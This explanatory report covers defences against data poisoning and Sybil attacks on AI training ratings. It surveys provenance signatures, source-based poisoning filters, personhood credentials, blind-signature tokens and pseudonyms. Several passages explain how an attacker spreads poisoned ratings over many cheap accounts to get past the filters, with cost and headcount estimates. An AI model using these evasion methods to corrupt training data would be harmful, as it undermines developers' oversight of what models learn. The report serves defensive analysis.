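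C2PA also recommends separate credentials for the parts of a dataset used for training, testing and evaluation. An attacker who can't change any example may still poison a model by moving examples between these parts or changing their order during training.

Individual files can carry their own credentials, so a photo from a camera that signs its pictures could keep that signature inside a larger dataset. This is the closest the guidance comes to authenticating contributors, and it doesn't cover whether two contributors are the same person. C2PA deliberately leaves such judgements to others. Its *Content Credentials* specification quotes principles that the standard should not rate provenance as "good" or "bad", only let people validate that the claims belong to the file.

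Governments have given similar advice. The US National Security Agency wrote *AI Data Security* (2025) with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that organisations sign original data and that each person who revises the data sign the revision. This explicitly includes data for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers. The document also recommends keeping data in a signed, append-only database where feasible, and checking the database before each training run. If the check fails, it recommends aborting the run and auditing the data.

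An organisation that signed its datasets and traced changes to its records could find out which employee had changed a rating and when, but it would know much less about the user who submitted the rating. The NSA recommends signing a dataset when it enters the organisation, after checking it for malicious material as far as possible. By then, fake users have already submitted their feedback.

The advice is least encouraging for text and images crawled from the web, because nobody has checked an original version, so there is nothing trustworthy to hash. NSA (2025) suggests, for example, trusting a captioned image only if it appears on many different websites. This is a majority vote among websites, and a Sybil attacker can add votes by registering more of them. The check still makes an attack more expensive, as Carlini and colleagues intended when they proposed it. The agencies advise organisations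 that can't afford to vet crawled data to avoid it until a system for establishing trust exists.

### Signatures from contributors

Signatures would provide more evidence about users if each user signed their own contributions. Maria's phone, for example, could sign her thumbs-up. The signed record would also need the date, the name of the service and a serial number. The company would store the signature with the rating so that a trainer could check it months later.

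This protects the record from the moment she makes it. An employee of the company could no longer turn her thumbs-up into a thumbs-down, or submit ratings in her name. If someone copied her rating a hundred times, the serial number would reveal the copies. The employee could still delete her rating, unless the company had already entered the rating's hash in a ledger. The employee could also invent a hundred new users, each with a valid key.

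Signing ratings makes them less private. Anyone who can check Maria's signatures against her key can link all her ratings to one another, even if her certificate doesn't name her. Anonymous credentials can reduce this problem, but they make the system more complicated.

Hardly any existing training text carries its author's signature. A crawler collects a forum post as plain text, with a user name at most. Browsers check a website's certificate when they open an encrypted connection, but the certificate only identifies whoever controls the domain at the time. Carlini and colleagues obtained valid certificates for every expired domain they bought. A certificate also leaves no signature on the page for a trainer to check later.

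Even hashes were rare at the time. Of the ten image datasets they examined, only the two old collections of faces came with cryptographic hashes of the images, and three newer datasets released after the first version of their paper had none. Signing old text now would achieve little. A forum could sign its posts from 2015, but that would show only what the forum holds today, and most of the people who wrote the posts never had a key. Contributor signatures are therefore realistic mainly for data that a company collects from now on through its own app, such as ratings, labels and uploads.

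### Judging each source by its effect on the model

A trainer who knows where each record came from can judge all the records from one source together. *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, 2017) proposed a filter based on this idea. The filter was meant to catch poisoned data before the model went into use, whereas earlier provenance systems had mostly helped investigators work out what went wrong after an attack.

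The trainer first chooses what counts as a source. A source could be a sensor, a user account or a firmware version, as long as the attacker can't forge it and poisoned records are likely to share it. Full cryptographic provenance isn't always necessary. A credit card company, for example, already knows which account each transaction belongs to.

In the main version of the filter, the trainer also has a small set of trusted records, perhaps checked by hand. Call the trusted set T, the untrusted records U and the records from source i Gᵢ. For each source, the trainer trains one model on all of U and another on U without Gᵢ, and tests both on T. The trainer discards the source if

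A(U \ Gᵢ, T) > A(U, T)

where A(X, T) is the accuracy on T of a model trained on X, and U \ Gᵢ means U without Gᵢ. The records of a discarded source leave U for good, and the trainer moves on to the next source.

Baracaldo and colleagues compared this with Calibrated RONI (Reject on Negative Impact), which judges each record separately. They simulated devices that sent data to a simple two-class classifier, so guessing would be right half the time. Honest devices sent only good records, and compromised devices sent only poisoned ones. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, when each device sent 50 records.

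| Devices compromised | No defence | Calibrated RONI | Filtering by source | All poison removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 85.8 | 89.0 | 83.4 | 93.1 |
| 20% | 62.1 | 65.9 | 72.8 | 93.0 |
| 30% | 50.2 | 50.6 | 73.0 | 92.6 |
| 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 83.3 | 92.5 |
| 70% | 50.0 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 91.4 |

With 20% or more of the devices compromised, filtering by source clearly did better than judging records one by one. At 10%, it did worse than no defence, probably because it threw out honest devices, losing 50 good records each time. Accuracy was higher with half the devices compromised than with a fifth, which is hard to explain except by chance. When each device sent 100 records, the filter stopped helping once half the devices were compromised.

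The filter also needs enough trusted data. In a test with two compromised devices and ten honest ones, it needed at least 120 trusted records to do better than no defence, and about 280 to remove nearly all the poison. It helped a lot with only 90 trusted records against a harder-to-craft attack on a classifier of handwritten 4s and 0s.

If no trusted records exist, the trainer can use a second version of the filter, which randomly splits each source's records in half, one half for training and the other for evaluation. To judge a source, the trainer trains one model with that source's training half and one without it, then compares them on the other sources' evaluation records. The trainer leaves out the source's own evaluation records so that the source can't supply the data used to judge it.

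Baracaldo and colleagues showed why with a small simulation in which one source had poisoned the data. When they removed that source's records from training but left them in the evaluation set, accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, so the filter would have kept the source. When they removed the records from both, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, but they didn't test this version further.

Both versions have limits unrelated to fake users. They require training a new model for every source, which is far fewer than one for every record but still impractical for a large reward model with 100,000 contributors. The study also considered only attackers who want to reduce the model's overall accuracy. A backdoor that affects only pictures with a small square in the corner would hardly change accuracy on ordinary test data, so the filter would be unlikely to discard its source.

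### Spreading the poison over many accounts

The filter depends on the attacker having few sources. In the test with two compromised devices, each sent 100 poisoned records, so removing either device visibly improved the model. If the attacker sends the same 200 records from 200 accounts, each group contains only one record. The models trained with and without that group then share the other 199 poisoned records, and both are about equally bad. With 280 trusted records, accuracy can only change in steps of about 0.36 percentage points, so the filter removes an account only if doing so corrects at least one more prediction than it spoils.

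The filter then judges records one by one, much like the method it was meant to improve on. At ten cents an account, the attacker has spent $20.

Many accounts do even more damage when the trainer has no trusted data. The filter removes an account's own records from the evaluation set, but records from the attacker's other 199 accounts remain, so a model scores better on them if it learns the poison. In the small simulation, poison left in the evaluation set was enough to reverse the result. With enough fake accounts, the filter might discard honest users' records because they contradict most of the evaluation data.

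Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that sources act independently and left collusion for future work. They suggested, but didn't test, another version in which the trainer starts from a model trained only on trusted records and adds one source at a time. Other fake accounts could no longer hide the effect of the one being examined, but a single record would still have very little effect to detect.

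A trainer could also group accounts by a shared trait, such as location or device type. Larger groups make the poison easier to detect, but they also include honest users who share that trait. To group accounts by owner, the trainer would have to know which ones belong to the same person, which even Meta can only estimate. If each person could enrol only once, the attacker in this example would need 200 people to split the poison as finely.

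## Enrolling each person only once

An attacker needs 200 people instead of 200 accounts only if each person can get just one key. Anyone can create any number of keys, so an issuer has to examine each applicant, certify one key, and refuse to certify another for the same person. Maria's university could do this easily because it keeps a list of its students. A chatbot company with users in every country has no such list, so it needs another way to recognise a person who has enrolled before.

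### Personhood credentials

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), by researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations, describes a certificate for this purpose. A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who. Each issuer must give a person at most one credential, and nobody must be able to track how people use their credentials. A holder has a different pseudonym at every service, and the services can't match these pseudonyms with one another or with the issuer's records, even if they all cooperate.

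Maria might enrol as follows.

1. She shows the issuer something that nobody else has and that she can't easily get twice, such as a passport number or an iris.
2. The issuer looks for it on a list of everything that earlier applicants have shown.
3. If it isn't there, the issuer adds it and lets Maria put one public key on a separate list of valid keys. Her phone keeps the private key.
4. The issuer keeps no record of which passport or iris goes with which key.

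Maria can later use a zero-knowledge proof to show a chatbot company that she holds one of the valid keys. Keeping the lists separate also protects her from the issuer, as long as the entries don't have matching timestamps or other clues that link them.

But it makes a lost credential hard to replace. If Maria's phone falls into a river, the issuer can't cancel her old key, because it doesn't know which one was hers. If it certified another, a dishonest applicant could claim to have lost a phone every week and collect about fifty keys a year. Adler and colleagues suggest letting keys expire after a short time. If every key expired at the end of the month, Maria would have to wait until then for a new one, and an attacker would gain nothing by pretending to lose a phone. An issuer could instead keep an encrypted record of who has which key, which makes recovery easier but weakens privacy somewhat.

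Proposals differ mainly in what the applicant has to show.

### Government identity

Many governments already try to give each person only one tax number or birth certificate, so an issuer can use these documents to limit enrolment. It checks that the document is genuine and records the number. The state is the root of trust, so the issuer's limit of one enrolment per person is only as reliable as the state's checks against duplicates. A passport is better evidence than a library card because it is much harder to get several, though someone with two nationalities may have two.

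It is hard to check remotely that an identity document is genuine. Many online services ask for a selfie with a driving licence, but Adler and colleagues note that AI tools can produce a realistic one without the person being present. Electronic passports are safer because they have a chip containing data signed by the state. A phone can read this data, and an issuer can verify it without judging a photograph.

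The European Union is building an identity system that could serve, almost as is, as the basis for personhood credentials. A 2024 regulation requires every member state to offer at least one EU Digital Identity Wallet, an app that stores official documents and is free for individuals. Each wallet contains a signed record called person identification data (PID), which must be unique within the member state. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) cites a European Commission discussion paper which concludes that having a PID would be enough to show that a user is human, provided that a rate limit prevents reuse.

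Under rules that apply from 24 December 2026, any organisation that relies on the wallets, including a website that asks for a PID, has to register first. Porcelli proposes that a single registered issuer ask on behalf of the websites. Once in each period, such as a month, the issuer asks a person's wallet to prove that it holds a valid PID, without requesting a name or any other detail. The wallet also supplies a pseudonym created for that issuer. The issuer then provides a fixed number of single-use tokens for that pseudonym, and the person uses one to start a session on a website. The websites only check tokens, so in Porcelli's reading of the rules they don't have to register.

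This arrangement leaves room for Sybil attacks because the issuer counts tokens per pseudonym, and one person can have several pseudonyms. The current wallet design lets a person hold more than one at the same organisation, or delete one and get another. A phone can also hold more than one wallet, each with its own pseudonyms. If the issuer allows ten tokens per pseudonym, someone who creates five pseudonyms gets fifty. The issuer could count PIDs instead, but only while it can recognise the same PID each time, and a privacy improvement now under discussion would have the wallet present each copy of a PID only once. The EU's technical framework still requires a limit on pseudonyms, but the current design doesn't support one. The law makes each PID unique within a country, but the wallet can't yet prove that uniqueness to a website anonymously.

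Few Europeans have a wallet so far. All 27 member states must provide one by 24 December 2026, but only three had done so by mid-September, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). *Where each country in Europe stands on EUDI Wallet adoption* (2026), a tracker run by the wallet company iGrant.io, still listed only three on 26 October, plus eight other European countries with public pilots. Even that count may be too high, because the tracker marks Denmark's app "Live / Pending" and notes that it doesn't yet offer all the functions of an EU wallet. Germany plans to launch its wallet on 2 January 2027, nine days after the deadline.

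A Latvian official said in early December that practically no country would meet the deadline. The Commission was then still working out how to certify the wallets, according to Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026). Residents will also be free not to use the wallets. At the end of 2026, a company could verify only a small part of its European users this way.

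### Iris scans

World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, uses people's eyes instead of their documents. An applicant looks into an "orb", a device about the size of a football, which photographs both irises. The system checks that the irises haven't been enrolled before and stores an encrypted record of them. When the person later needs to prove who they are, an app compares a picture from their phone with the orb's record. This check makes it harder to give a credential to someone else.

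Iris scanning has two advantages over government documents. Almost everyone has an iris, including people whose state has never given them papers. A person's iris is also the same in every country, so someone with two passports still counts once.

World says about 18 million people have enrolled, a figure Porcelli cites from a March 2026 white paper. The company had announced 6 million in 2024. Even so, 18 million is only about 0.2% of the world's population, and people can enrol only where there is an orb.

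In October 2026 World announced several large partners. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, reports that the video-calling service Zoom will show a blue badge beside verified participants, and that financial companies including Bain Capital and VanEck are adopting the system. Some will keep orbs in their offices so that employees can enrol at work. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World also launched tools for banks that combine its credentials with checks on AI agents. These partners mostly want to know that a caller or customer isn't a deepfake, whereas a company training a model on ratings needs to know that 2,000 raters are 2,000 different people, which is harder to establish.

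It is harder because World has to compare each new applicant with everyone already enrolled. With 18 million records, an error rate of one in a million per comparison would match each honest newcomer with about 18 strangers on average. Turning away no more than one honest applicant in a thousand would require an error rate of about one in 18 billion. These rates are illustrative, not World's own. A stricter matching rule produces fewer false matches but is more likely to miss a returning applicant whose second scan looks slightly different. Adler and colleagues add that an issuer has to consider whether the errors affect some demographic groups more than others.

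Someone who can tamper with an orb may be able to enroll without scanning an eye. World has published the device's design, and its chief product officer, Tiago Sada, told Fortune that "everything is open source and auditable". Publishing the design helps outside experts find mistakes in it, but doesn't show that a particular orb was built to that design. Adler and colleagues consider the problem of trusting such hardware unsolved.

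Regulators have objected mainly to how World collects data. Authorities in several countries have investigated the company, and some ordered it to stop enrolling people because they believed it was breaking local law. Spain's data protection agency did so in March 2024, after complaints that World gave people too little information, scanned minors and didn't let people withdraw consent. Some governments later lifted their restrictions.

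World replies that people don't have to hand over their photographs, and that its encryption leaves no central database that the company can read. This addresses the fear of leaked photographs better than it addresses the regulators' concerns. Any system that recognises repeat applicants has to keep some data to compare new scans with, and a person who withdraws consent will want that data deleted. But if World deletes it, the person can enrol again as someone new.

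### Vouching by friends

Some researchers have tried using friendships instead of relying on governments or biometric scanners. They argue that an attacker can quickly create a million fake accounts but can't get that many real people to befriend them. SybilGuard, which Haifeng Yu and colleagues introduced in 2006, was an early and influential example.

It relies on random walks. In a network of, say, a million honest people with ten friends each, a walk starts at one person, moves to a randomly chosen friend, then to a random friend of that friend, and so on. Mohaisen and Kim report that, in a network of this size, researchers expect a walk of 10 to 15 steps to be enough to end up almost anywhere among the honest members.

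Suppose an attacker adds fake accounts and persuades honest people to accept 100 of them as friends. Of the honest members' ten million links, 100 now lead to a fake. Each step of the walk has a one in 100,000 chance of taking one of these links, so a 15-step walk has about a one in 6,700 chance of reaching a fake. That chance is the same whether the attacker creates 100 fakes or 100 million. If the attacker had 100,000 links to honest people, though, about one walk in seven would reach a fake.

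In SybilGuard, an existing member and a newcomer each follow paths of this kind through the network, and the member accepts the newcomer if the paths cross. The paths have to be much longer than 15 steps because two short paths would seldom cross, but longer paths are more likely to reach fake accounts. Even so, for a network of a given size, the number of fakes that are accepted depends on how many links the attacker has to honest people, not on how many accounts the attacker creates.

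The root of trust is therefore the friendships, and the method fails when they are easy to form. Mohaisen and Kim stress that all such systems assume real trust between friends, the sort that comes from meeting face to face. On a social network where people accept requests from strangers, an attacker can collect thousands of links.

The systems also depend on the honest members forming one well-connected group. A real community with few outside contacts, such as speakers of a minority language who mostly befriend each other, has connections much like those of a cluster of fakes. The method would likely reject these people, from whom a chatbot company probably has the fewest ratings.

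Vouching is also better evidence that somebody exists than that they haven't enrolled before. Maria's colleagues can honestly vouch for one account, her cousins for another and her football team for a third. Adler and colleagues suggest a further check, such as comparing private profile pictures, but that would make the system partly biometric. Tournesol, a website that recommends videos based on users' comparisons, combines vouching with other evidence.

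SybilGuard accepts that a central authority could easily control Sybil attacks, without studying anyone's friendships, by issuing one credential per human being, checked against government numbers for instance. As Porcelli recounts, the paper objects that hardly any organisation could win the trust of every user in the world, and that asking for sensitive information would scare people away. Those objections have held up fairly well. World has run into both problems, and the EU wallets cover only one continent.

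### Accounts people already have

In June 2026 Dennis Jackson of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, described a proposal called PACT that requires much less. Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from bots, announced that it was working on the protocol with leading browser makers. PACT relies on somewhat scarce things that people already have, such as an established account, a paid subscription or a phone number, instead of enrolling them afresh.

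Maria's newspaper, for example, knows that she has paid for a subscription. It would give her browser an anonymous credential, which the browser would use to show other websites that she has a relationship with a service they trust. She wouldn't have to visit an office or show anyone her passport. By July the designers had published drafts of the underlying protocols, but browsers didn't yet offer them to the public.

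PACT could reach more people sooner than the other methods, since nearly everyone online has some account or phone number. But it doesn't establish that each credential belongs to a different person, because one person can have two phones and five subscriptions. For this reason, Adler and colleagues reject phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware security keys as proof that users are distinct. Porcelli objects that such an anchor costs an attacker no more than it costs an honest user.

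That is true of each account, but a large attack needs many of them. The 2,060 accounts in the illustrative attack on Arena would cost $206 with phone numbers at ten cents each, but $20,600 for the first month with subscriptions at ten dollars a month. PACT's protection depends almost entirely on which accounts a website accepts. It adds little to the defences that attackers already get past if the website accepts ten-cent phone numbers, but it would make a large attack expensive if the website required subscriptions or accounts that take years to build up. Even then, a company couldn't use PACT to find out how many people had rated an answer.

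### When a service accepts several issuers

No issuer covers everyone, so a service with users around the world will probably accept several. Each issuer may enforce its own limit perfectly and still know nothing about the others' lists. Porcelli gives the resulting limit as a sum:

N(p, s, e) ≤ Σ kᵢ

N(p, s, e) is the number of different visitors that person p can appear to be on site s during period e. The sum covers all issuers the site accepts, and kᵢ is the number of identities that issuer i allows each person in that period. The limit holds only if every issuer is honest and nobody enrols twice with the same issuer.

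Suppose a chatbot company accepts credentials based on passports, credentials from World and credentials from universities, and each issuer allows one per person. Maria could then rate the same answer three times. An attacker who wants to spread 200 poisoned records over 200 accounts would need only 67 people, and the 2,060 accounts for the attack on Arena would take 687. This is worse than limiting each person to one account, but far better than letting one person open them all. Adler and colleagues argue for limits of this kind, reasoning that three credentials per person are much easier to tolerate than a hundred.

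One weak issuer can add a lot to this sum. If the company adds an issuer that accepts phone numbers, an attacker who can buy 1,000 numbers gets 1,000 more identities, however carefully World examines irises. Every extra issuer makes attacks easier, and a lax one can make the other issuers' checks ineffective.

Even a single category can contain many issuers. A PID is unique within a member state, so a service that accepts all 27 countries' wallets relies on 27 separate registers. Someone who qualifies for a PID in both France and Belgium could have two identities. Few people would qualify in many countries, though, and Adler and colleagues recommend considering this overlap when choosing issuers. If two states issue credentials only to their own residents, an attacker would find it difficult to get both.

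Two issuers that rely on the same national identity card could also compare their lists, without revealing names, to check whether a card has already been used with the other. This doesn't work when one issuer has card numbers and the other has iris scans, since nothing connects the two. It may also upset people who chose one issuer to avoid the other.

A single worldwide issuer would solve the problem of people enrolling more than once. Adler and colleagues oppose it because anyone who distrusted that issuer would have to use it anyway or go without a credential, and because people harmed by its mistakes would have no other issuer to turn to.

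### Who is left out

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to World Bank figures cited by Adler and colleagues, and 3.3 billion have no official digital identity they can use online. Refugees have particular trouble getting and keeping identity documents. The EU wallets will exclude most people who live outside the EU, and residents without a suitable phone. World excludes people who live far from an orb or refuse to be scanned, and paid subscriptions exclude people who can't afford them.

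When a service uses credentials to choose its training data, exclusion also affects what the model learns. A chatbot trained only on verified ratings would learn the preferences of people who have passports, recent phones and enough trust in an issuer to enrol. Other people might still use the chatbot, but they would have had no say in its training.

Adler and colleagues, who defend personhood credentials, recommend that services ask for them only for additional features, so that nobody loses access to the basic service. A chatbot company could let anyone talk to the model and require a credential only before a rating counts towards training. This would keep the chatbot open, but it wouldn't restore the lost ratings. Adler and colleagues also suggest adding an issuer that many of the people left out by the other issuers already use. That would bring back some ratings, but it would also increase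 the sum in Porcelli's formula.

They also argue that the alternatives exclude people. Fees shut out poorer users, and services that can no longer tell people from AI may start to distrust strangers or demand full identification from everyone. Personhood credentials might give some people their first usable proof of identity online. This last argument is convincing only for issuers that don't require government papers, because someone who can't get a passport can't get a credential based on one.

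### What an issuer can refuse or withdraw

An issuer whose credentials become necessary online gains power over the people who hold them and the services that accept them. It may decide which services can use its system. India's national identity scheme, Aadhaar, already requires private companies to apply to the government before they can identify people by their Aadhaar numbers. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, or ban the import of the hardware needed to enrol with any other issuer. Adler and colleagues also worry that a private issuer's interests may differ from those of its users, especially when the scheme is tied to a cryptocurrency, as World's is.

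The usual safeguard against a badly behaved issuer is competition, because people can enrol with another issuer and services can stop accepting the first. Adler and colleagues also propose outside audits, published code and a rule that issuers keep as little information as possible. Competition helps least when all the issuers depend on the same document, such as a state identity card, because a state that cancels someone's card cuts them off from every issuer.

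Porcelli concedes that a state would have this power in his own design, and that even improved versions would not remove it. A state that revokes a person's PID stops them from getting new tokens. Their existing tokens remain valid until the current period ends, and the state can't see how they used them. If the state runs the issuer, or can obtain its records, it also learns who has tokens and how often they collect them. It still can't tell what they read or rated, but under some governments people may not want to be on a list of token holders.

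How long tokens last determines how quickly revocation takes effect. If they last a year, a journalist whose PID the state revokes in January could keep using them until December, and so could a thief who stole them from somebody's phone. If they last a week, both would lose access within days. Adler and colleagues favour short expiry because it limits theft and makes lost credentials easier to replace, but it would also let a hostile state silence its critics faster.

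## Proving a credential without revealing a name

A company that trains on ratings needs to know how many each person has submitted, but Maria may not want it to know which ones are hers. Each rating comes with the conversation it refers to, and she may have asked the chatbot about a rash, a divorce or a plan to leave her job.

Removing her name doesn't help much if all her ratings stay together under one key. *BLC* (Checco, Bianchi and Leith, 2015), a paper on recommender systems, points out that a person's set of ratings is often unique. Someone who can match it to outside information, such as reviews posted under a real name, can work out whose it is. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on Digital Identity Wallets* (2025) similarly warns that anyone who can see and link a person's wallet transactions can build a profile of that person.

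But if a company can't link any records, it can't tell how many came from the same person. Cryptographers have found compromises. Maria can receive a limited supply of anonymous tokens and use one for each rating, or she can use a stable pseudonym that nobody can connect to her activity anywhere else.

### Signing without seeing

Tokens rely on blind signatures, which David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s for untraceable payments. The issuer signs a message it can't see, as a notary might sign the outside of a carbon-lined envelope and leave a signature on the paper inside. *RSA Blind Signatures* (Denis, Jacobs and Wood, 2023) specifies a modern version that produces ordinary RSA signatures, so existing software can check them.

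In RSA, the issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. To sign a number m, it raises m to the power d and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. Anyone can check the signature by raising it to the power e and taking the remainder again, which gives back m. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but the arithmetic also works with n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7.

1. Maria's phone picks a random serial number and hashes it. Suppose the hash is m = 5.
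2. The phone picks a random blinding factor, r = 2, and multiplies m by rᵉ. That gives 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 after division by 33. The phone sends 7 to the issuer.
3. The issuer raises 7 to its secret power. 7⁷ is 823,543, which leaves a remainder of 28, and the issuer returns 28.
4. The phone divides 28 by the blinding factor and gets 14, which is the signature.
5. Anyone can check it with the public numbers: 14³ = 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5.

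The blinding factor drops out because the issuer's secret power undoes the public one:

(m · rᵉ)ᵈ = mᵈ · rᵉᵈ = mᵈ · r (mod n)

Dividing by r leaves mᵈ, exactly what the issuer would have produced by signing 5 directly.

When Maria spends the token, the issuer may see 5 and 14. It can't link them to the 7 and 28 in its records, because other hashes fit those numbers equally well. For example, if the hash had been 2 and the blinding factor 26, the phone would also have sent 7. Because the phone chose its factor at random, the 7 gives the issuer no evidence that the hash was 5, however fast its computer is.

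This also prevents the issuer from checking what it signs, so its signature shows only that somebody entitled to a token received one. To make tokens expire at the end of the month, the issuer has to use a new key every month.

### A token from issue to spending

Privacy Pass is a set of internet standards for carrying such tokens between browsers and websites. Its designers wanted to help users of Tor, who faced repeated CAPTCHAs because the network hides their internet addresses. Suppose an issuer that has verified Maria allows her 100 tokens a month, and a chatbot company wants one with every rating.

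1. Maria's phone creates 100 random serial numbers, blinds them and sends them to the issuer.
2. The issuer checks that she hasn't already had her tokens for the month and signs all 100. The phone removes the blinding and stores the tokens.
3. When she taps the thumbs-up, the company's server refuses the rating at first and replies with a list of the issuers it accepts.
4. The phone sends the rating again with a token attached.
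5. The company checks the signature with the issuer's public key, which it can do without contacting the issuer. It also looks for the serial number on its list of spent tokens. If the number isn't there, the company adds it and accepts the rating.

The company now knows which issuer vouched for the rater and that the rater had a token left. It can't tell whether the same person sent yesterday's rating. Even if it shares its records with the issuer, the token itself won't reveal who received it, though an internet address or a cookie might.

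Cloudflare and Apple have deployed Privacy Pass, and Apple devices use it to skip CAPTCHAs. According to Porcelli, today's issuers check only that someone has solved a puzzle or owns a genuine device. They don't check that the holder is a person, or that the person hasn't enrolled before. A variant with built-in rate limits never got beyond drafts, which expired in September 2026.

### Anonymous ratings in a recommender

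In 2015, Checco and colleagues sketched a way to use blinded tokens for ratings. Their recommender groups people with similar tastes and gives each group one shared name, or "nym". If 40 people share a nym and 12 of them have rated a film, someone who knows that Maria belongs to the group still can't tell whether she is one of the 12. In their tests, the system's predictions were about as accurate as those of recommenders that track individuals.

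A shared name also makes an attacker harder to detect. One nym normally submits many ratings of the same film, so fifty ratings from one person look much like ratings from fifty people. To limit this, Checco and colleagues propose that each user create tokens with serial numbers, blind them and have the recommender sign them. Users would have to log in or pay to get a signature, or could get only a limited number in a given time. They would then spend a token to submit a rating anonymously.

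Checco and colleagues describe the proposal in a single paragraph and neither built it nor tested it against an attack. They also mistakenly say the recommender would prevent double use by keeping the serial numbers of all the tokens it has issued. Blinding hides these numbers from the recommender when it issues the tokens, so it could only record each number when someone spends the token.

Their design does address a drawback of tokens that particularly affects recommenders. A recommender learns that people who like one film tend to like another, and it can't learn this from ratings that aren't linked to each other. The nyms restore enough of the link for useful predictions. But users choose their own nym, so an attacker with 100 tokens could spend them all in a small group, where they would have the most effect.

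### A different name in every place

If a company needs to know which ratings came from the same person, Maria can use a per-service pseudonym. Mayrhofer, Lehmann and Shelat (2025), in *A Brief Note on Cryptographic Pseudonyms for Anonymous Credentials*, describe how an EU wallet could compute one:

pseudonym = PRF(seed, service ‖ index)

The seed is a long random number that never leaves Maria's control. The service is a fixed identifier, such as the company's web address, and ‖ means that the phone writes the two values one after the other. PRF stands for pseudorandom function, a kind of hash that needs a secret key, here the seed. The same inputs always give the same result, but nobody without the seed can predict a result or tell that two results came from the same seed. Maria therefore has one name at the chatbot company and an unrelated one at a film website, and both stay the same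 whenever she comes back.

Anyone could send the company a random string and call it a pseudonym, so Maria's phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that she holds a valid credential, that the credential contains a sealed copy of her seed, and that she computed the pseudonym from this seed and the company's address. This sealed copy, called a commitment, prevents her from switching to another seed later. It also hides the seed from the issuer, which could otherwise compute her pseudonym at every service.

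Mayrhofer and colleagues state the privacy requirement as a game. A service picks two users, Alice and Bob, and may ask for their pseudonyms in any number of other contexts. A coin flip decides which of them registers a new pseudonym, and the service guesses which user it was. The system is private if the service does hardly better than chance, even with the issuer's help.

The index sets how many names each person may have. If a service allows three, the phone proves that its index lies between 1 and 3 without showing which one it used. The limit holds only if the issuer accepts one seed per person. Someone who gets two seeds accepted can have six names, so the issuer has to keep a record of the sealed seeds or copy the old one into each new credential.

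Cryptographers call such a value a nullifier when a service uses it only to catch repeats. Its context can be as narrow as a single question. In an example from Parity, a blockchain software company, Alice votes on two proposals, using a different alias for each. A second vote on the first proposal would produce the same alias, so the system would reject it, but nobody can see that one person cast both valid votes. A chatbot company could use "answer 5512" as the context and accept one rating of that answer from each person.

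The seed creates a new risk, because anyone who obtains it can compute all of Maria's pseudonyms, including the old ones, and find her records in any dataset that includes them. She still needs a way to copy the seed to a new phone, or she would lose her pseudonyms if she lost the old phone. Mayrhofer and colleagues recommend encrypted backups, but worry that a powerful adversary could force people to export their seeds. Maria's phone must also check the web address of any site that asks for a pseudonym. Otherwise a quiz website could ask for the one she uses at the chatbot company and look her up in a leaked dataset.

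Some versions are vulnerable to future quantum computers. One efficient construction raises a hash of the service's address to the power of the seed. A quantum computer could recover the seed from the result and link pseudonyms that services had collected years before. Mayrhofer and colleagues mention versions without this weakness that are less efficient but still practical. Blind signatures also avoid it, as long as the issuer generated its key properly, because the blinded numbers contain no information to recover.

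### What a trainer gets for each loss of privacy

How much the company can do with the ratings depends on the method and, for pseudonyms, on the context. The table assumes that the company learns nothing from internet addresses, cookies or the ratings themselves.

| | Tokens | Nullifier for each answer | Pseudonym for each dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company cap a person's total ratings? | Yes | No | Yes |
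| Can it refuse a second rating of the same answer? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can it judge one person's ratings together? | No | No | Yes |
| Can it remove everything a known poisoner sent? | No | No | Yes |
| If one rating reveals who Maria is, how many others does it expose? | None | None | All in that dataset |

A person with 100 tokens can use them all on the same answer, which may be an attacker's most useful strategy. A company could prevent this by asking for both a token and a nullifier with each rating. This would cap each person's total and stop repeat votes, without letting the company link any two ratings.

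The company couldn't investigate much, either. The filter that Baracaldo and colleagues tested evaluates all the records from one source together. Under a token system every record is its own source, so a person who sends 200 poisoned ratings is as well hidden as someone who spreads them over 200 accounts. If each person has one pseudonym for the dataset, the filter can group the 200 ratings again. The company can also give less weight to a person who has rated far more than everyone else, or examine the rest of someone's ratings after finding a bad one.

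Deletion also works differently. An honest user could keep a list of the tokens she spent and, if she changed her mind, ask the company to delete those records. A poisoner wouldn't hand over such a list, so the company could remove only the ratings it had already identified as bad.

For reward models and other systems that train on ratings, a pseudonym for each dataset is probably the better choice, but it puts Maria's privacy at risk. If one conversation mentions her street and her employer, anyone who recognises her can read all her others in the dataset. A company could reduce the damage by starting a new dataset, with new pseudonyms, every month, but then a poisoner it caught in March could return in April under a new one.

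### Tokens from an EU wallet

In Porcelli's Clear Human Web, a single issuer gives Privacy Pass tokens to people whose wallets hold a PID. Each token opens a session in which the visitor can make many requests. The issuer's key lasts for one period, or epoch, and all the tokens it signed expire with it.

His limit on the identities one person can have at a site, the sum of the quotas k that the accepted issuers allow, follows from these rules. A session costs a token that the site hasn't seen before. The site accepts only tokens signed with the current key of an issuer on its list, and each issuer signs at most k of them for each pseudonym in an epoch. Porcelli also works out how much a person can do with those identities:

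requests per person ≤ (Σ kᵢ) × R × T

R is the number of requests the site allows per unit of time, and T is the length of a session. Suppose a site like Arena accepts tokens from only one issuer, which gives each person 30 a month, and each token opens a one-hour session of up to 60 interactions. One person can then make 1,800 interactions a month, so the simulated attack on first place, which took 206,000, would need 115 people to complete within a month.

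Thirty tokens would be too few. The issuer can't see where people use their tokens, so it can't set a separate quota for each site, and people need enough for all their reading. Porcelli expects issuers to set k well above 30. With 1,000 tokens a month, four people could carry out the attack by having a program run their sessions in parallel. The site could shorten its sessions or lower its rate limit, but either change would also affect honest visitors.

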